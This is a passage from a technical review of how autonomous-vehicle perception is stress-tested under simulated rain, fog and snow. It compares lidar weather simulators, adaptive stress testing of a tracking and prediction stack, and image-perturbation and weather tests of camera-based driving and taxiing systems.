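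Kilic and colleagues also treat the laser pulse as infinitely short. A real pulse is several metres long, so the echoes of neighbouring drops overlap and add up, and a group of drops can return a stronger echo than a car even when no single drop would. They acknowledge this but leave it out to keep the calculation simple. LISA also doesn't simulate water on the sensor's window or spray from other cars. Leaving out the water on the window is a serious omission, because in ordinary rain it matters more than the drops in the air.

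These modelling choices have large effects. Kilic and colleagues ran PointPillars, the type of detector that Delecki and colleagues later tested, on KITTI scenes with rain from three simulators. Its average precision for cars of medium difficulty was 74.8% in clear weather, 29.2% with LISA, 13.6% with an earlier rain model by Goodin and colleagues, and 74.2% with an earlier fog model by Bijelic and colleagues, which Kilic's team adapted for rain. The fog model adds a term for the sensor's gain to the signal when it should multiply the signal by it, so it could count an echo of zero as detectable. That may explain why its rain barely lowers the detector's precision. Whether the detector looked robust in a stress test would therefore depend heavily on which rain model the test used.

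### Why fog gets only an average

For fog, LISA skips the individual drops. It calculates the average loss, removes points below the threshold and adds range noise to the rest.

Fog droplets are so small and numerous that placing each one in a simulation would take a great deal of computing and give nearly the same signal loss every time. By the formula for a single drop, a droplet 10 micrometres wide and 1 metre away produces an echo about 280 times too weak for the lidar to detect. At 20 droplets per cubic centimetre, the beam to a car 30 metres away contains more than a million of them, so random differences between beams almost cancel out.

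But this shortcut also leaves out the combined light that the droplets scatter back, which the lidar can detect even when each droplet's echo is too weak to detect alone. LISA's fog can therefore remove a car from the scan but can't add false points in front of it. The fog also has only two densities, moderate and strong, each with a fixed extinction coefficient across all scans.

### Modelling the received signal

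The fog model of Hahner and colleagues also includes the echo from the fog itself. It represents the received signal over time as the sum of two parts. The object contributes a short peak, which is the clear-weather peak multiplied by e^(−2αR). The fog contributes a broad echo from all the air between the sensor and the object. This echo is strongest a short distance from the sensor, because the transmitter and receiver sit side by side and their fields of view don't overlap right in front of it.

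The algorithm takes a recorded point and its intensity and compares the peak of the object's echo with the peak of the fog's echo. If the object's peak is higher, the point stays in place but becomes dimmer. If the fog's peak is higher, the point moves to the distance of that peak, multiplied by a random factor between ½ and 2. Without this factor, all the false points would lie on a perfect circle around the car. The method reproduces a pattern in real recordings, where few fog points appear on the side of the road with a hillside, because the hill's echo is stronger than the fog's, and many appear over open ground on the other side.

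Hahner's printed algorithm never deletes a point, even if both peaks would be too weak for the sensor to detect. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, LISA removes a dark car 30 metres away, while Hahner's model either leaves the car's points in place with 3% of their intensity or turns them into clutter near the sensor. A detector might lose the car with either model, but clutter can also make it report an obstacle that isn't there.

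The algorithm also differs from LISA in how it handles reflectivity. It estimates the laser's emitted power from a point's recorded intensity, assuming that every object has the same reflectivity. The intensity therefore appears in both peaks and cancels out of the comparison. As a result, the algorithm always treats a white van and a black tyre at the same distance the same way, while in LISA the van would remain visible from further away than the tyre.

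Hahner and colleagues also assume that the fog is equally dense everywhere, so their model can't represent drifting banks. Like LISA, it can only change points that already exist. If a beam went into open sky in clear weather and returned nothing, the model has no point to change, although fog could well have produced an echo there.

### Snowflakes one at a time

For snow, Hahner and colleagues place individual flakes around the sensor. Each of the lidar's lasers sweeps out its own flat disc, and the algorithm adds non-overlapping flakes of random size and position to each disc until it contains the right amount of snow. The flakes are opaque spheres that reflect 90% of the light.

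The algorithm then calculates which flakes each beam hits and what share of the beam's width each flake blocks. A flake close to the sensor can shade other flakes and the car behind them. Each flake and the car add a peak to the received signal, in proportion to the share of the beam that reaches them. The assumed pulse spreads each peak over about 3 metres, so the peaks of neighbouring flakes merge. LISA compares drops separately, so their peaks cannot merge. If the highest point of the combined signal comes from flakes, it becomes a false point. Otherwise, the car's point stays but loses intensity according to how much of the beam the flakes blocked. A beam that hits no flakes is unchanged, whereas LISA weakens every echo by an amount that depends on distance.

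Snow also leaves roads wet, and a film of water reflects a laser beam forwards, away from the sensor. Hahner and colleagues model this separately. They estimate the sensor's noise level from the recorded echoes of the dry road, calculate the weaker echoes that a wet road would return, and delete the ground points whose echoes fall below the noise level. Their snow simulation removes points only in this step. One limitation they list is that it models wetness only on the ground, not on cars or pedestrians.

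The amount of snow in the air depends on both the snowfall rate and the speed at which the flakes fall. Snowfall of one millimetre per hour (measured as water), with flakes falling at 0.2 metres per second, puts five times as much snow in the air as snowfall of two millimetres per hour with flakes falling at 2 metres per second. A tester who varied only the snowfall rate could therefore rank the scenes in the wrong order.

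The method is slow, taking up to several seconds per point cloud. This hardly matters for training data, but a search might simulate 2,000 runs of ten sweeps each. At two seconds per sweep, simulating the snow alone would take 11 hours. To save time in training, Hahner and colleagues calculated the flake patterns in advance and loaded them from disk. That works for single images, but in a sequence, reusing one pattern would keep the flakes in the same positions around the car from sweep to sweep.

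### Rain inside a driving simulator

All of these models depend on a recorded drive, so the traffic can't react. In *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) added rain to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator in which the roads, vehicles and lidar are all virtual. They focused on the spray that wheels throw up on wet motorways, which the other models leave out.

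Yang and colleagues' program calculates how much water each rear wheel throws up, both from its tread grooves and from the wave it pushes aside. The amount from the tread is proportional to vehicle speed and to the depth of water in the grooves. An empirical formula gives the depth of water on the road from the rain rate, the slope, the surface roughness and the distance the water has to drain. A random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 imitates puddles, which break real spray into separate clouds. The droplets then move under gravity, crosswind and the turbulence behind the vehicle. The program removes them when they hit something, after 1.5 seconds, or when they are more than 75 metres from the lidar. Yang and colleagues generated 10,000 frames this way, with traffic at 80 to 100 km/h and rain of 30 to 60 mm/h.

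The simulator simplifies both the droplets and the optics. Every droplet is 1 millimetre wide, although real spray ranges from 0.2 to 6 millimetres, and the program handles droplets in clusters of ten to save computing time. CARLA can't calculate how strongly a surface reflects laser light, so a neural network trained on real recordings predicts each point's intensity from its colour, its distance, the type of object and one of four weather categories. Including the weather category reduced the average error only slightly, from 0.0871 to 0.0848 over all conditions, and in heavy rain the error rose from 0.0685 to 0.0700. With a wider field of view, including it reduced the error in every weather category. Yang and colleagues set the share of missing points from statistics of real recordings, and describe no rule by which rain makes a distant car's echo too weak to detect.

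| Model | Starts from | Severity set by | What can happen to a point | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, rain or snow | recorded points | precipitation rate | disappears, jumps to a drop, or shifts slightly | overlapping echoes, spray, wet window |
| LISA, fog | recorded points | type of fog | disappears or shifts slightly | echoes from the fog |
| Hahner, fog | recorded points | extinction coefficient | dims or jumps to the fog's echo | lost points, fog banks |
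| Hahner, snow | recorded points | snowfall rate and fall speed | dims, jumps to a flake, or disappears from wet ground | wet cars and people |
| Rain in CARLA | virtual traffic | rain rate and vehicle speed | lands on spray | range of drop sizes, physical loss of range |

Whether a search can use these simulations is a separate question from how well they match real weather and whether models learned from real scans match it better.

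### What a search needs from a weather model

Unlike training-data generation, AST requires a controllable seed, a severity setting, and a probability for each disturbance.

Replaying seeds only works if the seed controls every random process in the simulator, as Lee and colleagues assume. This is easy to arrange in LISA, which is a short calculation on one point cloud, but harder in a driving simulator, where the spray, traffic and vehicle physics may each have their own source of randomness. If the seed doesn't control one of these sources, the same list of seeds can produce different runs, and the averages in the search tree no longer describe a single state.

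LISA's severity setting is the rain rate. Delecki and colleagues let the search choose among 5, 10 and 15 mm/h in some experiments and among 20, 30 and 40 mm/h in another. Without such a setting, the search could only vary where the drops fall at a fixed rain rate.

The probability is the hardest part. It is simple for the disturbance model that Delecki and colleagues used on a single car, in which each of the car's m lidar points disappears independently with probability θ. The probability of removing a particular set of n points is

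p = θⁿ · (1 − θ)^(m − n)

With θ at 0.1, each additional missing point makes the disturbance nine times less likely. Removing 15 points is about 2 × 10¹⁴ times less likely than removing none, so the search strongly favors removing as few as possible.

A simulated shower involves many more random draws. In the example above, one beam meets about 230 drops, each with its own size and distance, and at most one of them affects the point cloud. A score that adds up the log-densities of all the draws would mostly reflect drops that changed nothing, and two seeds with the same effect on the lidar could get very different scores. Scoring only the outcome for each point (lost, false or kept) would avoid this, but the probability of each outcome would have to be worked out first.

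The rain rate needs a probability too. A score that covers only the drops falling at a given rate does not account for downpours being rarer than drizzle. Kilic and colleagues draw rain rates from an exponential distribution, which favours light rain, but they chose it to generate training scenes. A tester would need the distribution of rain rates where the car will drive.

The problem is clearest in fog. At a fixed density, LISA's rule for which points disappear is deterministic, so a new seed changes only the few centimetres of range noise. In Hahner's model, the seed affects where the false points land but not which points become false. To stress-test a lidar in fog, the search would have to vary the density. It would need a probability for each density and a rule that links one sweep to the next, since fog does not thicken and clear within a twentieth of a second. Delecki and colleagues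 used only rain when they ran the search on the whole set of recorded scenes.

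## What did the search find in a lidar perception system under simulated rain?

Delecki and colleagues presented their study at the IROS robotics conference in Kyoto in October 2022. They first let the search delete lidar points from a single car, then ran it on 123 recorded scenes with rain simulated by LISA.

### The software and the recordings

The system under test combined three modules from 2019 and 2020 that researchers often use as baselines on nuScenes. PointPillars, the detector, divides the ground into a grid, summarises the points above each cell with a small neural network and uses the resulting map to draw boxes around vehicles. AB3DMOT, the tracker, uses a Kalman filter, which predicts where each box will be at the next time step and corrects the prediction with the new detection. CoverNet, the prediction module, ranks candidate trajectories for every tracked vehicle that is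 not parked.

All 123 scenes had clear weather, so the only rain was simulated. They came from the validation split of nuScenes, which is separate from the training data. This separation matters because a detector can do unusually well on scenes it was trained on.

The study counted both tracking failures (an error of more than 2 metres or a lost track) and prediction failures, in which the predicted path ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's actual position. A car at 50 km/h covers 15 metres in about a second, so small errors in predicted speed don't count as failures, but predicting a left turn for a car that drives straight on usually does. For the single car, Delecki and colleagues applied this limit to CoverNet's most likely trajectory. In the rain experiments, they counted a failure only if the five most likely trajectories all missed by more than 15 metres.

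### Fifteen points removed from one car

For the first experiment, Delecki and colleagues picked a car that was turning left and gradually leaving the lidar's view. On the undisturbed recording, the software tracked the car and predicted its path well. Early in the search, AST removed points at every time step. Later it found failures with fewer missing points, and in the best one, removing only 15 points reversed the software's estimate of the car's heading.

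Iterative salience occlusion, the single-frame attack run on the same car, is a white-box method. It uses the detector's internal features to find the points that contribute most to recognising an object, and deletes those first. It removed 112 points over all time steps. The detector never found the car, so the system produced no track or predicted path for it.

AST therefore needed less than a seventh as many points, but the two methods had different tasks. The attack had to hide the car at every time step, while AST needed only one serious error in the track or the predicted path. A fairer test would let the attack disturb a single time step and count the same failures. With access to the detector's internals, it might then need fewer than 15 points. The study also doesn't report results for removing points from this car at random, so it is hard to tell how much searching was needed to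 find the failure.

### Rain in 123 scenes

The rain experiments had three versions. The first used heavy rain (20, 30 or 40 mm/h) and the second used light rain (5, 10 or 15 mm/h), and in both the search looked for failures of either kind. The third also used light rain but counted only prediction failures. The search stopped after at most 2,000 iterations in each scene.

The main baseline, random sampling, drew the same kinds of rain at random for the same number of iterations and kept the most likely failure it found. The white-box attack involved no rain. To shorten its running time, Delecki and colleagues limited it to 100 iterations per time step and to points inside the labelled vehicle boxes.

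| Failures counted | Method | Scenes with a failure | Points removed from the failing vehicle | Points moved or removed in the whole cloud | Observations of the vehicle before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and prediction | White-box attack | 69.1% | 8.1% | 0.11% | 5.75 |
| Tracking and prediction | Random, heavy rain | 25.1% | 0.047% | 3.94% | 12.2 |
| Tracking and prediction | AST, heavy rain | 51.2% | 0.041% | 4.10% | 7.54 |
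| Tracking and prediction | Random, light rain | 22.1% | 0.031% | 3.54% | 13.9 |
| Tracking and prediction | AST, light rain | 31.7% | 0.027% | 4.00% | 8.63 |
| Prediction only | Random, light rain | 21.9% | 0.052% | 3.19% | 16.5 |
| Prediction only | AST, light rain | 29.3% | 0.077% | 3.41% | 9.46 |

The 51.2% is the share of scenes (63 of 123) in which the search found at least one failure within 2,000 iterations, not how often the software fails in heavy rain. Random sampling gives a better idea of how rare the failures are. In about three quarters of the scenes, 2,000 independent random runs in heavy rain produced no failure, so the chance of failure in any one run of those scenes is probably below 0.15%.

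### How much better than random?

In heavy rain, AST found failures in 63 scenes and random sampling in about 31, a gap too large to attribute to chance. In light rain the gap is about 12 scenes, and for prediction failures about nine. If the two methods had used separate samples of 123 scenes, chance alone would produce gaps at least that large roughly 8% and 19% of the time. Both methods used the same scenes, which should make the comparison more precise, but the paper doesn't report how many scenes had failures that only one method found.

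Some of the search's advantage in heavy rain could also come from learning to choose 40 mm/h whenever that helps, since random sampling mixes the three rain rates. Delecki and colleagues do not report which rain rates their failures used. Comparing the search with random runs at a constant 40 mm/h would show how much of the advantage came from choosing heavier rain and how much from picking the right drops at the right moment.

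The failures that AST found also came sooner, after an average of 7.54 observations of the vehicle, against 12.2 for random sampling in heavy rain. The difference is well outside the margin of error. It is unclear how many seconds this represents. At the lidar's rate of 20 sweeps a second, 7.54 observations would take less than 0.4 seconds. But nuScenes labels its boxes only twice a second, so they would take almost four seconds if the search used only labelled sweeps.

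AST's prediction failures also had higher log-likelihoods than those from random sampling. Part of this difference probably comes from AST's shorter runs, because a run that ends sooner accumulates fewer penalties.

On a desktop computer with a 2017 graphics card, AST took an average of 90 minutes per scene, compared with 60 for random sampling and 200 for the white-box attack. Running AST on all 123 scenes would take almost eight days, although the scenes are independent and could run in parallel. In 90 minutes, random sampling could have made about 3,000 runs per scene instead of 2,000. Giving it as much time as AST would therefore improve its results slightly, but the extra 1,000 runs per scene would be unlikely to double the number of scenes in which it found a failure.

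### Does the amount of rain matter?

Random sampling found failures in 25.1% of scenes in heavy rain and 22.1% in light rain. This difference of about four scenes is surprisingly small, since the heavy rain was on average three times as intense. The extinction formula in LISA's documentation implies that the beam should lose about twice as much light per metre when the rain is three times as intense. Yet the share of the point cloud that moved or disappeared rose only from 3.54% in light rain to 3.94% in heavy rain.

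One possible explanation is the flaw in LISA's detection threshold, which can delete points even without rain. Delecki and colleagues excluded errors the software already made on the original recording, but that recording had not passed through LISA, so errors caused by these deletions would still count as effects of rain. If many tracks also failed at a rain rate of zero, much of the failure rate would come from the simulator's settings.

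The averages cover only runs that ended in a failure, and the failing scenes may differ between heavy and light rain, so this is only a suspicion. The rate at which the search found failures rose from 31.7% in light rain to 51.2% in heavy rain, which suggests that heavier rain gives a search more damaging disturbances to choose from even when it hardly changes the average run.

### Tracking fails before prediction can

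When both tracking and prediction failures counted, the methods found only tracking failures. Delecki and colleagues explain that CoverNet can predict a vehicle's path only while the tracker is following it. Poor detections make the tracker fail first, and the run ends before a wrong prediction can appear. The first five rows of the table therefore provide evidence only about the detector and tracker.

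The prediction-only runs fill this gap by continuing after a tracking failure. AST found prediction failures in 29.3% of the scenes and random sampling in 21.9%. The white-box attack found none because it makes vehicles undetectable, which leaves nothing to predict. A disturbance that leads to a wrong prediction has to be milder or better timed, because the detector must still find the vehicle but get its position or heading wrong.

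Searching over sequences can reveal failures that testing the detector alone would miss, such as when the software tracks a car but predicts that it will drive the wrong way. Testing only the detector with the white-box attack would miss these failures despite producing the highest failure rate in the table, 69.1%.

### How small were the disturbances?

Delecki and colleagues conclude that their method finds failures with smaller disturbances than the baselines do, but the table supports this less clearly than the abstract suggests.

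The first difficulty is that the table's unit may be wrong. The table lists the share of the failing vehicle's points that AST removed in heavy rain as 0.041%. At that rate, even a car with 1,000 lidar points would lose less than half a point. An average can be that low if most of the failing vehicles lost no points, but then something else, such as false points in front of them or errors in distance, must have caused the failures. The numbers may also be fractions with a percent sign added by mistake. In that case, AST removed 4.1% of the vehicle's points, and the white-box attack, at 8.1%, removed twice as many instead of 200 times as many.

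Neither reading obviously explains why the tracks failed. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather*, Park, Kim and Shim (2024) deleted lidar points at random before a neural network labelled each remaining point as car, road, building and so on. The network's score for cars fell only from 96.8 to 96.3 out of 100 with half of all points gone, and to 86.1 with 90% gone. Labelling points is a different task from drawing boxes, and nearby cars dominate such a score because they have the most points. Still, a random loss of 4% should hardly matter for a car with plenty of points.

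The failing vehicles may therefore have been far away, with only a few lidar points even before the simulated rain was added. Delecki's team does not report their distances. The failure criteria do not distinguish between losing a car at the far end of the street and losing one directly ahead, although only the second is likely to affect the next few seconds of driving. A table of failures by distance, or by whether the vehicle was in the recording car's path, would be a much better measure of safety than the failure rate.

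AST's disturbances were not clearly smaller than those from random sampling. AST removed slightly fewer points from the failing vehicle in the heavy-rain and light-rain runs, but both differences are within the margin of error. In the prediction-only runs it removed about 50% more (0.077% against 0.052%), though that difference is uncertain too. It also disturbed slightly more of the whole point cloud in all three versions. The averages cover different sets of scenes because AST succeeded in more of them, and some of the extra scenes may have needed a stronger disturbance.

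The white-box attack removed far more points from individual vehicles than the rain did, but it left the rest of the point cloud unchanged. Overall, it changed only 0.11% of all points, compared with about 4% for the rain. Realism is a better argument for AST than the size of the disturbance, because rain affects the whole scene, whereas no weather selectively disturbs the points that a particular neural network relies on most.

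### A car that seems to cut in

In one prediction failure, the recording car is waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle just to its left starts to drive straight ahead. CoverNet predicts this correctly on the original data. With the rain that AST found, the detected boxes make the vehicle appear to turn right, and the predicted path crosses into the recording car's lane.

Delecki and colleagues suggest that this error could make a self-driving car brake hard for no reason. But in this scene the car is already standing still, so it would probably just wait a little longer before moving off. The same error would be more serious at 50 km/h, because a sudden stop can cause a rear-end crash.

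The open-loop test had no planner and could show neither outcome, nor could any of the 123 scenes end in a collision.

### Newer detectors, end-to-end systems, fog and snow

No later study seems to have repeated this search with a newer lidar detector, an end-to-end system, or simulated fog or snow. Delecki and colleagues named end-to-end systems, in which one network replaces the separate modules, as a key next step. Their code is public, but the *PerceptionAdaptiveStressTesting* entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, shows no change since March 2022 and only one derived copy.

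It is therefore unknown whether a current system would do better than 51.2%. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that earlier research had not established whether recent detectors are more robust or have inherited the weaknesses of older ones. It compares two of the latest detectors with older models under deliberate attacks. *Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) ranks six detectors by how strong an attack they withstand. Both studies aim perturbations at a detector's weak points, so they cannot replace a search for likely failures in rain. Trackers have received even less attention. *Robust Single Object Tracking in LiDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025) describes bad weather as unexplored for software that follows a single object through lidar data.

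Other researchers have used parts of the method for different purposes. Park and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent to choose which lidar points to delete, much as AST did with the single car. Their agent works on one sweep at a time and does not account for how likely a deletion is, because it is meant to produce difficult training examples. In *Acceleration method for generating perception failure scenarios based on editing Markov process*, Cai (2024) caused failures in BEVFusion, a newer detector that combines camera and lidar, by varying the movements of other cars in a simulated underground car park, without disturbing the sensor data.

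The closest work on fog is *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024), which adds the fog equations of Hahner and colleagues to the CARLA driving simulator. CARLA's own fog changes only the camera images. The paper tests several end-to-end driving systems that use both camera and lidar, with 80 drives for each system and type of weather. One of them, InterFuser, completed 82.5% of its drives in clear weather. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, it completed 76.3% when the fog affected only the camera and 50.0% when it also affected the lidar, so a test with CARLA's standard fog would have missed most of the decline.

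Li and colleagues also searched for failures, but not for the most likely ones. They fixed the fog at a visibility of 30 metres and let the search vary the traffic, the light and the water on the road, without assigning probabilities to these changes. They mainly tested Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They abandoned the search on a second system, Autoware, because it kept mistaking fog points for obstacles at any visibility below 100 metres, and a search is worthwhile only when failures are rare.

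Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, also tested Apollo. They searched 24 types of camera and lidar fault with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the most damaging disturbances found so far. The faults include rain and snow on the sensors, which LISA leaves out. A failure counted only if Apollo drove the same scenario safely without the fault. Tian and colleagues then reproduced more than 60% of their failures with a real vehicle. Delecki's team did not try this with the failures that AST found in rain.

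## How is camera perception stress-tested?

A disturbance to a camera image can change every pixel, whereas simulated rain changes about 4% of a lidar point cloud and can only remove points or shift them along their beams. A full-HD image has about two million pixels with three colour values each, so a disturbance at a single time step is a set of about six million numbers. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* that the number of disturbances a search would have to sample grows exponentially with the number of input values.

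Random pixel noise falls far short of the worst disturbance because most of it cancels out. Suppose a network's output is a sum over 128 equally important pixels, and a disturbance can change each pixel by at most δ. The worst disturbance moves every pixel in the harmful direction and changes the output by 128δ. If each pixel goes up or down at random, the typical change is only √128 · δ, or about 11δ. The best of 5,000 random tries reaches about 42δ, a third of the worst case. For a colour image of 200 × 360 pixels, the best of 5,000 tries reaches less than 1% of the worst case. Real networks respond to small changes in roughly this way, although they are not simple sums.

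### An aircraft that steers by camera

Julian and colleagues tested a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow painted lines, a task close to lane keeping. The aircraft, a Cessna 208B, taxis at 5 metres per second in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. Once a second, a camera on the right wing takes an image, and a neural network uses it to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. These two estimates determine the rudder command.

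The network receives a camera image reduced to 8 × 16 pixels. The software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the rest to greyscale and divides it into boxes of 16 × 16 pixels. It then averages the 16 brightest pixels in each box, presumably because an ordinary average would wash out the thin painted lines. The network has only 32 neurons in its hidden layers, so it is small enough to analyse exactly.

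The system works well in ordinary conditions. Julian and colleagues ran 400 random simulations under four kinds of cloud cover, with the aircraft starting up to 5 metres off the centreline and up to 20 degrees off course. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline.

Julian and colleagues searched for harmful images with Marabou, a program that proves statements about neural networks. Given an image, Marabou determines whether changing each pixel by at most δ can alter the rudder command by at least ε. It either returns an altered image that does this or proves that none exists. They repeated the search with different values of ε until they found, to within a small tolerance, the largest possible change in the rudder command and the image that causes it.

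The search then only has to choose the bound δ, and Marabou computes the pixel changes. The sign of δ determines whether the disturbance pushes the rudder command up or down. With two choices per step, there are 2²⁶ (67 million) sequences of 26 steps. If the search chose whether to raise or lower each of 128 pixels, a single image would have 2¹²⁸ possible patterns. The likelihood score also depends only on δ, and smaller changes count as more likely.

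This method gives up part of the black-box principle, because Marabou needs the network's weights. The flight simulator remains a black box.

### The swinging path off the taxiway

A run counted as a failure if the aircraft strayed more than 10 metres from the centreline before travelling 200 metres along the taxiway. In the main experiments, Monte Carlo tree search chose at each step whether to apply the full disturbance in one direction or the other.

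| Largest change per pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Failure found? | Steps to failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | no | – |
| 0.027 | no | – |
| 0.028 | yes | 26 |
| 0.029 | yes | 24 |
| 0.035 | yes | 21 |
| 0.040 | yes | 11 |

The critical bound is near 0.028, or about seven grey levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. It is not a proven safety limit, because Marabou's proofs apply to single images. The tree search could have missed a sequence at 0.027 that pushes the aircraft off the taxiway.

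At 0.040, pushing the aircraft left at every step was enough to take it off the taxiway. At 0.035 it was not, and the search instead steered the aircraft right first, then sharply left across the centreline and off the other side. With six choices per step, the aircraft swung back and forth until the swing carried it off the taxiway. A test that always picked the most damaging push to the left would have missed the last two failures, because each depends on first moving the aircraft the other way.

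Giving the tree search more choices made its task harder. With six choices, it needed 46 steps to reach a failure because it also had to try many weak disturbances. Deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the value of each choice, found a failure in 27 steps with the same choices. But deep Q-learning ran for 24 to 36 hours, while the tree search took one to six hours.

Random pixel noise failed to push the aircraft far off course. Julian and colleagues drew 5,000 random patterns at each step and applied the one that changed the rudder command the most, which took about as long as running Marabou. With the noise bounded at 0.035, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres.

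The failures also pointed to a weakness at the gaps between the centreline's painted dashes. The disturbances darkened the lines at the edge of the taxiway until they were hard to make out, and the aircraft crossed the centreline in one of these gaps, where the same bound on the pixels allowed a much larger change in the rudder command. To check whether the gaps mattered, Julian and colleagues replayed the learned disturbances from different starting points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed between dashes and stayed on the taxiway when it crossed elsewhere. This is good evidence because they formed the explanation from one failure and then tested it on other runs.

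The method would be hard to transfer to a car. Object detectors are too large for exact proofs, so a tester would have to replace Marabou with an approximate attack, which can find a harmful image but can't guarantee that it is the worst one. The disturbances are also unnatural, since they adjust 128 pixels to suit a particular network, which weather doesn't do. Julian and colleagues suggest skid marks and reflective puddles as more natural disturbances for future tests.

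### Fog as a single number

Weather simplifies the search in a different way, because a few physical quantities determine how all the pixels change. For fog, the standard formula is Koschmieder's law, which Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use to add fog to clear images:

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Here J is the brightness of a pixel in clear air and I is its brightness in fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera from a distance d. The airlight A is the brightness of the fog itself, which replaces the light that was lost. As in the lidar models, β is the extinction coefficient and the visibility is about 3/β.

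If the visibility is 150 metres, β is 0.02 per metre, and the transmission for a dark car 50 metres ahead is e^(−1), or 0.37. If the car has a brightness of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the airlight is 0.8, the car's pixels brighten to 0.1 × 0.37 + 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.54. The road beside it brightens from 0.4 to 0.65. The contrast between car and road falls from 0.30 to 0.11, and at 100 metres it would be 0.04.

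A lidar would get back 14% of its light from the same car because its pulse crosses the fog twice. The camera receives 37% of the light from the car, but the fog also scatters light into every pixel.

The formula assumes equally dense fog everywhere. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), which applied the formula to street scenes, calls this a strong assumption but considers the images a good approximation of real fog if the transmission is accurate for each pixel. Calculating the transmission requires the distance to everything in the image. *SynFog* (2024) notes that accurate distances are hard to obtain outdoors and that errors in them leave holes and sudden jumps in the fog.

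Mohamed and Huang estimate the distances with a neural network because lidar measurements would leave the far background clear. They also add fog to the lidar data with the model by Hahner and colleagues, using the same β. If each sensor had its own fog setting, a search testing a system that uses both could find failures in which the camera is in dense fog and the lidar is in clear air.

### Overlays and rendered weather

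Koschmieder's law is applied as an overlay, which changes a finished image. Overlays work on real recordings and in any simulator, but they only change what they explicitly model. For example, adding falling rain to an image of a sunny street doesn't make the road shine or produce puddles.

A driving simulator can render weather as part of the scene. In CARLA, the rain setting adds puddles, falling drops and water on the camera, and lowering the sun changes the shadows and glare. Rendering takes time, and the images may not closely match real weather.

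### Apollo stops in the fog

Cho and Behl (2020), in *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, let a learning agent control rendered weather while Baidu's driving system Apollo drove through a virtual copy of a place in Sunnyvale, California. At each step, the agent could change the time of day, rain, fog, road wetness, and the position and speed of one other car. It received 100 points if that car and Apollo collided. Otherwise, it received a higher reward the closer in time the two cars were to colliding.

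When the agent set the fog to 100%, Apollo could no longer read the traffic light and stopped in the middle of its drive without a collision.

Cho and Behl consider stopping logically correct but warn that other vehicles might hit a car that stops suddenly. A person in such thick fog could not have read the light either, and driving on would have been worse. But a careful driver would have slowed down as the fog thickened and tried not to stop in a traffic lane.

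Apollo did not fail by the agent's standard, which counts only collisions as failures. Tian and colleagues use a broader definition in their tests of Apollo. They count a violation if the car blocks other road users or fails to reach a destination that it reaches without the disturbance. By that definition, the stop in the fog would be a failure if the car completes the same drive in clear air.

A result at 100% fog is not very informative, because an engineer would want to know the thinnest fog in which Apollo stops detecting the traffic light and how abruptly it then brakes. The agent's reward did not include the likelihood of the weather, so it did not favour thinner fog. Adaptive stress testing would have penalised extreme fog as unlikely and pushed the search towards that threshold. But if fog density is the only variable, ten runs at ten densities would find the threshold without any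 learning.

Cho and Behl also report no comparison with random settings, which would often have included dense fog, so it is unclear whether the agent's training contributed anything. In a second experiment, the agent controlled only the speed of the other car. It made the car stop in front of Apollo and reverse into it, another example of the unlikely behavior a search can settle on when unlikely actions are not penalized.

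### Weather from real records

In *DeepQTest*, Lu, Yue and colleagues (2023) avoided implausible weather by using real weather data from San Francisco. They trained 12 models with deep Q-learning, one for each combination of four weather conditions and three rewards. Each reward was based on one measure: time to collision, distance to obstacles, or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). Apollo was again the system under test, on four simulated roads.

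*DeepQTest* worked best overall with the reward based on time to collision. With that reward, it produced more realistic collisions in less time than DeepCollision, an earlier reinforcement learning method. *DeepQTest* also caused more collisions than random or greedy choices did. It took an average of 10.57 seconds to cause a realistic collision.

That average covers all four weather conditions, so it does not show how much the weather contributed. The weather also seems to have been part of the setting, while the models selected the other conditions. This keeps changes in the weather realistic, but the search can only find traffic that is dangerous in the recorded weather, not the slightly denser fog that would make harmless traffic dangerous.

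### Tests with fixed settings

Many camera tests apply a list of disturbances at a few strengths and measure how much performance drops, without searching for failures. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) listed how each component of a camera can fail, including rain, ice, condensation and dirt on the lens. They tested six object detectors under 130 settings based on this list, then injected failures into a simulated driving agent.

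A list of settings does not specify when a disturbance should occur. In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) chose the timing by analysing hazards in advance. They tested the driver-assistance system openpilot with faulty radar and vehicle-sensor data and with images altered to imitate rain, fog, snow and blur. They injected faults when a wrong command would be dangerous, such as when the car was already close to the vehicle ahead and gaining on it. This covered more hazards than injecting faults at random. AST has to find such moments by trial, which takes more runs but can also reveal dangers that the analysts did not anticipate.

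Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested camera detectors across a sweep of fixed settings at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In CARLA, a car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles an hour while five camera detectors try to detect it. The detectors pass if their average confidence reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres from the sign, the distance it needs to stop. Three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, combined with four levels of obstruction, gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 runs. Another 1,056 runs used more extreme settings. Fog and a low sun had the greatest effect of all the weather and light settings.

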